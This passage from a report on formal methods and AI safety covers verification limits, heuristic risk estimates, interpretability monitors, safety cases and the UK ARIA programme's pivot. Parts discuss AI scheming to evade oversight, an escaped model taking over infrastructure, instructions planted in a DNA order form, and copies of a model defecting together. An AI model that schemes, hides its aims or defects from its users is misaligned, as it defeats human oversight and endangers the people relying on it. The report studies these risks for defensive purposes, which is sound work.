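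Löb's theorem would matter more if an AI could prove most of its changes and then tried to replace its own formal system with a stronger one. People could reserve that decision for themselves. This would take little work with a proof checker such as Metamath's, whose few hundred lines seldom need to change. But benchmarks and learned evaluators go out of date as systems improve, so people have to keep revising them. Each revision needs a new argument that the evaluator still measures the right thing, and the old proofs and tests can't supply it.

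## How safety research changes if the guarantees cannot be had

Advanced AI could end up without guarantees for three reasons. Large networks may stay too complicated to verify. People may never manage to write specifications and world models that cover the dangers they care about. Or researchers may solve both problems, but only after companies have deployed the systems that needed the guarantees, or at a price nobody will pay. Each outcome would make some current research pointless and barely affect other work. The people who run Britain's £59 million programme on AI with mathematical guarantees have already redirected it, mainly because AI is advancing faster than they had planned.

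### If nobody can verify large networks

If nobody ever proves that an interesting property of a large language model holds for every input, research on tighter bounds for transformers would lose most of its safety purpose, as would attempts to train chatbots to be easier to verify. Compact proofs could still help researchers grade explanations of small networks, but they would not become safety guarantees. Verification of networks built for narrow tasks, such as aircraft collision avoidance, would continue as before.

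Much of the other safety work never depended on seeing inside the network. For example, gatekeepers that check proofs about programs would still work. Security engineers can also secure a model without knowing how it works inside. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that protect AI models from hostile governments, using strict partitions, formal methods and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a chip that can only run models, with the weights stored in write-once memory. These designs require proofs about chips and software, but not about what the weights have learned.

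Hardening other people's computers is useful too. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out that people agree secure infrastructure is a public good, whatever they think about AI. It adds that the threat of superintelligence could justify hardening infrastructure such as power grids much more than ordinary threats would, because this might make it harder for a model that had escaped its owners to take over.

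If people can't prove guarantees about networks, they also have to keep monitoring them after release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI, and used it to argue for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Gödel's kind of limit doesn't rule out a proof about one particular system, as the previous section explained, but the advice is sensible even if the theorem matters little in practice.

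### Estimates that start from independence

Without proof, researchers can still aim for something better than testing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in California, is looking for heuristic explanations, which use a network's internal workings to estimate how it will typically behave. Gross and colleagues suggested a similar approach after worst-case errors ruined their shorter proofs.

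Suppose a model writes dangerous instructions for one request in 1,000, and a separate filter fails on one request in 1,000. From these two numbers alone, the best upper bound anyone can prove on the chance of both happening at once is one in 1,000, because the two failures might always coincide. If they are independent, the chance is one in a million. A heuristic estimate starts by assuming independence and changes when someone finds a reason why the failures are related. For example, an obscure dialect might confuse both the model and the filter, and account for half the failures of each. Both would then fail together on about one request in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate, but the estimate would stay wrong if nobody noticed the dialect.

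The two-neuron network from earlier in the report shows how knowing the mechanism improves an estimate. If the inputs are random, each neuron is active half the time, so someone who assumes the neurons are independent will estimate that both are active a quarter of the time. Someone who sees that one neuron computes x1 − x2 and the other x2 − x1 will correct that estimate to zero.

Mathematicians have long reasoned about prime numbers in this way. Around a million, about one number in 14 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one n in 191. But if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and accounting for all larger primes lowers it to about one in 145, which agrees closely with the actual counts. ARC would like a general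 procedure that does this for a neural network, revising its estimate with each new observation.

Such a procedure could estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. It might also detect when a model gives a normal answer for an abnormal reason. The DNA company in the earlier example wanted to know whether its model had approved an order because the rules allowed it or because the customer had planted an instruction in the order form. The company could build an explanation of why the model approves ordinary orders. If a planted instruction causes an approval, that explanation won't account for it, and the company can hold the order even if the written argument looks perfect.

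So far, the evidence that this can work is thin. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate how often small language models would produce particular, very rare words. Extrapolating from the models' internal activations beat plain random testing, but a third method did better still. It seeks out inputs likely to produce the rare word, then corrects for that selection. In early 2026, Hilton described a collection of tiny networks as a challenge for the field. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and the team had tried and failed to understand one with 432.

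A heuristic estimate can mislead even when every observation behind it is true. Someone who wants a low number can report the observations that lower it and leave out those that raise it. In a proof, missing information can weaken a bound but never make it false. Anyone who relies on heuristic estimates therefore has to trust whoever gathered the observations, or give critics the time and access to look for others.

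### A less complete explanation of the network

Both heuristic explanations and proofs about what a network's activations mean would need a detailed account of its mechanism. Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading groups in this area, has become less hopeful of producing one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

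Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text has proved easier. According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic bases some of the monitors it runs in production on tools that do this, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Proving that a large model is honest would depend on a step-by-step formal account of its computation, so without that account the proof is out of reach. For everyday safety, moving from proof to imperfect monitoring may well be an improvement. A monitor that translates a model's activations correctly nine times out of ten can still alert people to many problems, whereas a proof in which one step in ten is wrong establishes nothing. But the monitor's mistakes may not be random, and it could be least accurate on the unusual activations that people most need to understand.

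### If nobody can specify harm or model the world

If networks became easy to verify but people still couldn't write down what to prove, better verifiers would do little to make chatbots safer, because their worst failures involve deception and manipulation. Guarantees about effects in the open world, such as a proof that a DNA sequence can't cause disease, would also lose their purpose. Research would continue on properties whose meaning is already clear, such as memory safety, encryption, spending limits and which model produced a reply.

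David Dalrymple, who led the British programme until 2026, still thinks world models are technically feasible. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview that year on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that good scientific theories are short, while good engineering designs can be incomprehensibly complicated. An AI could therefore produce an enormous proof about an enormous design, as long as the proof rests on scientific assumptions that people can just about understand. He wants the world model to support a proof that, say, the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, rather than to forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

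Dalrymple also thinks that many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would have to audit those assumptions with help from AI. That would take a long time, so even if he is right about the science, his plan may not help with an AI that companies release next year. The plan also applies best to power grids and factories, where short theories work. He offers no comparable theory of how a reader responds to a persuasive message.

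A guardrail can use many world models if no single one can be trusted. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed estimating an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm, and blocking the action if the bound is too high. Their system would assign probabilities to many theories about the world based on the evidence so far. To estimate this bound, it would look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic rather than average over all of them.

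Suppose a hospital's AI proposes an unusual dose of a drug:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of serious harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The drug acts as in most patients | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Her kidneys clear it slowly | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| It reacts with her other medicine | 0.1% | 1 in 10 |

The average chance of harm is about 1 in 6,700, which the hospital might accept. But if the guardrail's bound covers every theory with a probability of at least 0.01 per cent, the bound is 1 in 10 and the guardrail blocks the dose.

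A low threshold makes it less likely that the guardrail will ever exclude the true theory. If one of the theories is exactly true and the system updates its probabilities correctly, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, however much data comes in. So if the true theory starts with a probability of at least 1 per cent, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 per cent will always include it, with 99 per cent confidence. As long as the true theory is included, the bound is at least as high as the real risk.

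This gives a form of guarantee without requiring anyone to choose the right theory in advance. But the true theory still has to be on the list, and nobody can list every way a drug or a message might do harm. Exact updating over a rich set of theories would take far too much computation, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the proved bound would become an estimate. The guardrail could also be much too cautious, because with enough theories, some barely plausible one will predict disaster from almost anything. Overapproximation causes the same problem for ordinary verifiers. People also still have to define harm. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that makes such predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

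### Putting different kinds of evidence into one argument

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for every part of the argument. Engineers use safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. A common layout divides a claim into smaller claims until each one has direct support from evidence such as a test, an inspection or a proof.

The DNA company might claim that no customer receives a listed fragment without a licence. That depends on four smaller claims: the program screens correctly, the list is up to date, the printer makes only what the program approves, and staff don't bypass the system. A machine-checked proof can support the claim about the program, but biologists have to vouch for the list, engineers have to test the printer, and an auditor has to interview the staff.

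If the company has a 1 per cent doubt about each of the four claims, its doubt about the whole is at most 4 per cent, whether or not the four problems are independent. A perfect proof about the program reduces the total only to 3 per cent. To reduce it further, the company should probably spend its next pound on the list or the staff, and a safety case makes this clear. The percentages are judgements, though, and people who want to sell DNA may set them too low.

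AI companies have begun to write arguments of this type. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out how one could argue that a model is incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while evading oversight. Their evidence came from 16 evaluations of stealth and of the model's awareness of its own situation. The models of the time did poorly enough for the argument to work. But the argument no longer applies once models improve enough to pass the evaluations. Someone then has to argue that a model will not scheme even though it could.

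*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews how researchers construct these arguments and aims to supply reusable patterns for claims and evidence. Reuse is difficult, however. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial in which four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played roles at a fictional robot maker, RobotCorp. They examined whether RobotCorp could use Google DeepMind's argument about scheming as part of its own safety case.

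Carmakers routinely buy brakes along with the supplier's evidence about them, and add their own protections where that evidence falls short. The evidence about an AI model can leave a wide gap, because a model that is too weak to escape oversight in a laboratory may have new opportunities once it controls a robot arm and a company's network. RobotCorp could respond with a limit on the arm's force and a monitor outside the model's reach, both of which are easier to verify than the model.

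Proofs have a similar problem outside the organisation that produced them. Ammann, who took over the British programme from Dalrymple, observes that a proof is useful only to the extent that other parties are willing to act on it. A regulator has to be sure that the proof applies to the system the company is actually running, but may not be allowed to see all of that system.

Most of the evidence in AI safety cases will come from evaluations for some time, and specialists have favoured this kind of practical work. The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to score research areas for importance and tractability, and ranked the areas by the product of the two scores. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work ranked lower. They answered in early 2025, before AI could write proofs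 about real software on a large scale, so they might score the tractability of formal methods higher today.

### If the proofs come too late

Suppose researchers could make both networks and specifications manageable, but needed fifteen years to do it. A project that takes ten years to produce its first useful result would not protect anyone from the AI of the next five, although its theorems would still be correct and it would still have scientific value. Researchers would give priority to projects with earlier benefits, even if their guarantees were narrower. This is roughly what has happened at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

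ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the real economy under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. All three parts of the programme have since changed.

| Part | Original plan | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | Mainly for the control of physical systems | Also for software, hardware and scientific modelling, with more money |
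| Machine learning | Fund a dedicated team to develop AI that uses the tools | ARIA stopped the selection in November 2025 |
| Applications | Run physical systems, such as power grids, with quantitative guarantees | Start with cybersecurity |

The machine-learning part of the programme ended abruptly. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that he would probably not select any team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and he now thought that general AI models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without the programme's help.

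In its May 2026 statement of aims, the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of its whole budget, to the tools. Ammann attributes this to faster AI progress. The new emphasis on making society more resilient came instead from the fading prospect of agreement on gatekeepers.

The programme also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. The first round was meant to lead to a safer way of using AI than an open-ended chat service. According to Ammann's programme, that plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous, dual-use AI openly available, which events had proved wrong. A guarded interface does little to reduce the risk if anyone can use an unguarded one instead.

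The change came partly because proofs were getting cheaper. If ordinary models learn to write proofs, a public agency doesn't need to pay for a specialised model, and if proofs cost less, a programme that ends in 2027 can realistically aim to secure real software. Dalrymple hoped in November 2025 that AI would make verified software "faster and cheaper", and by the following October Anthropic had published AI-written proofs for 123 libraries. The same progress also left less time to secure software, because AI that can prove a library free of memory errors can usually find and exploit such errors in libraries that nobody has verified yet.

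Dalrymple had in mind a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet, which gives attackers a way in. Researchers can also find out sooner whether their tools work if they test them on software rather than on a power station. ARIA planned to release the tools openly and expected AI companies to use them to train new models, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. The programme, which aims to reduce the risks of powerful AI, would then help to make AI more capable, though in a skill that defenders need.

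A newsletter on guaranteed safe AI has shifted in the same direction. It is now called *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025), and its editor describes a pivot towards AI security.

Guarantees about physical systems may still be possible. Work on the general theory of modelling continues, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. But the programme's history shows that some of the people most committed to the idea doubted it would be ready in time, given the pace of politics and deployment. The choice of cybersecurity would also make sense for someone who doubts that good world models are possible, since a firewall needs a far less complete world model than a hospital does.

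### Dalrymple's change of view

In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple says his programme never set out to prove an AI safe. It would treat unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", which is dangerous but useful inside a well-engineered vessel. People would give the contained AI a problem and take out only an artefact, such as a program or a small single-purpose neural network, along with a proof. They would then deploy the artefact rather than the AI.

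Like Ammann, Dalrymple would give the AI only problems with one correct answer. The specification for a face mask might begin with cost, weight and filtration, then add some fifty tie-breaking rules about things nobody cares about, such as which shape has the smoothest curves. The AI would have to prove that its design is the only one that satisfies every rule. He estimates that tasks that people could specify this tightly account for 5 to 12 per cent of economic output. That would be a huge market, but a company that accepted the restriction would give up the rest.

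He thinks this is technically feasible even for a superintelligence, and that the container could hold for 20 or 30 years. When he proposed the plan in 2022, he expected it to take five to ten years, while one critic expected 30 to 60. However, he now says it would already have to be ready to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous AI.

The plan also needed international coordination so that everyone with enough computing power would use AI in this way or an equally safe one. Dalrymple gave up on that after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a huge project to make its own advanced chip-making machines, which now come from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that China's leaders have reason to think the project will succeed, whether or not it does, and so have less reason to agree to slow down.

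His other reason is more hopeful. For years he asked each new language model questions about ethics and wisdom and found the answers poor, but in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 began to impress him. He also cites experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code behaved badly in unrelated conversations, even praising Hitler. He takes this to mean that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction, so training a model on almost any virtue should also improve the rest of its character. His estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent.

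The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread from one area to another. They are much weaker evidence that good behaviour will last under pressure, or in a model that has reasons to hide its aims. A model that had only learned what thoughtful people like to hear would probably also give wise answers to a philosopher's questions. Dalrymple accepts that he cannot pass his evidence on to others, and recommends that people talk to the models themselves.

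Dalrymple still expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes that a large coalition of well-intentioned ones will contain them. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked what would happen if each system had a small chance of betraying its users. Dalrymple replied that if 20 AIs work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. If they defect independently, the chance of that is far below one in a billion billion. But as with the model and the filter, the calculation depends on independence. If the 20 are copies of one model and a single message can turn them all, the chance is back to 1 in 1,000 a day, or about once in three years.

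Dalrymple would give each AI different instructions and preferably use different models. That should help, but companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so the models may all share some flaws. Formal proof still has a role in his new plan, because AIs that can prove claims to one another don't have to trust each other's intentions. This works for claims about a piece of software, but an AI can't use it to prove that it will remain loyal.

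### Whether powerful AI should wait

Ammann's approach assumes that AI agents can do much of the modelling and proving without people having to trust them blindly, and she doesn't claim it will work for AI of unlimited ability. In her May 2026 statement, she writes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

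A proof checker rejects false proofs from any source, but an AI that works against its users could still decline to find the proofs that matter most, or suggest specifications with a subtle gap. The approach therefore works best in a middle range of capability, where the AI can do years of expert work in days but people can still direct it and understand the specifications it drafts. Dalrymple's confidence in containing a superintelligence extends well beyond that range.

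If only proof can control a very powerful AI, and nobody can yet supply the proof, one can conclude that nobody should build one. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to this when they call provable safety the only path to controllable general AI. When Labenz asked about good safety cases in the interview, Dalrymple said "you just don't build it", which he called an extremist answer.

The argument for waiting assumes that only a proof can make the risk acceptable. Someone who thinks that monitoring and a careful safety case can do so has no reason to wait. Society accepts bridges and medicines on the basis of tests and safety margins, and a demand for formal proof would have stopped both. Defenders of waiting reply that an AI, unlike a bridge, might look for ways to cause further failures. They add that people can learn from a bridge's collapse but may get no second attempt with an AI more capable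 than they are. These are serious reasons to demand better evidence for AI than for a bridge, but they don't establish that the evidence has to be a proof.

A rule to wait for proof also has to specify what must be proved. If people never manage to specify harm, requiring proof of harmlessness amounts to a permanent ban, and the rule's supporters should say whether they would accept one. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a more definite condition, though they may not have intended to, when they discuss terrorists who use advanced AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Provably safe machines could interrupt such an attack at several points, so a rule could ask developers to wait until DNA printers and drones reject unapproved jobs. Governments could at least check whether that had happened, though they would also have to deal with the old machines still in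 use.

Waiting requires competitors to agree. Dalrymple thinks coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more, but they don't, and many companies and governments would rather race than have everyone slow down. He thinks a dramatic accident might change that. Meanwhile, he considers a narrower agreement realistic, in which the United States and China would both offer their most capable models only to vetted organisations. Each side could keep developing AI, so neither would have to trust the other to stop.

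In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bengio and Russell signed the appeal, which doesn't mention formal proof. Scientists could in principle reach that consensus based on estimates, evaluations and safety cases, if these became much better than they are now.
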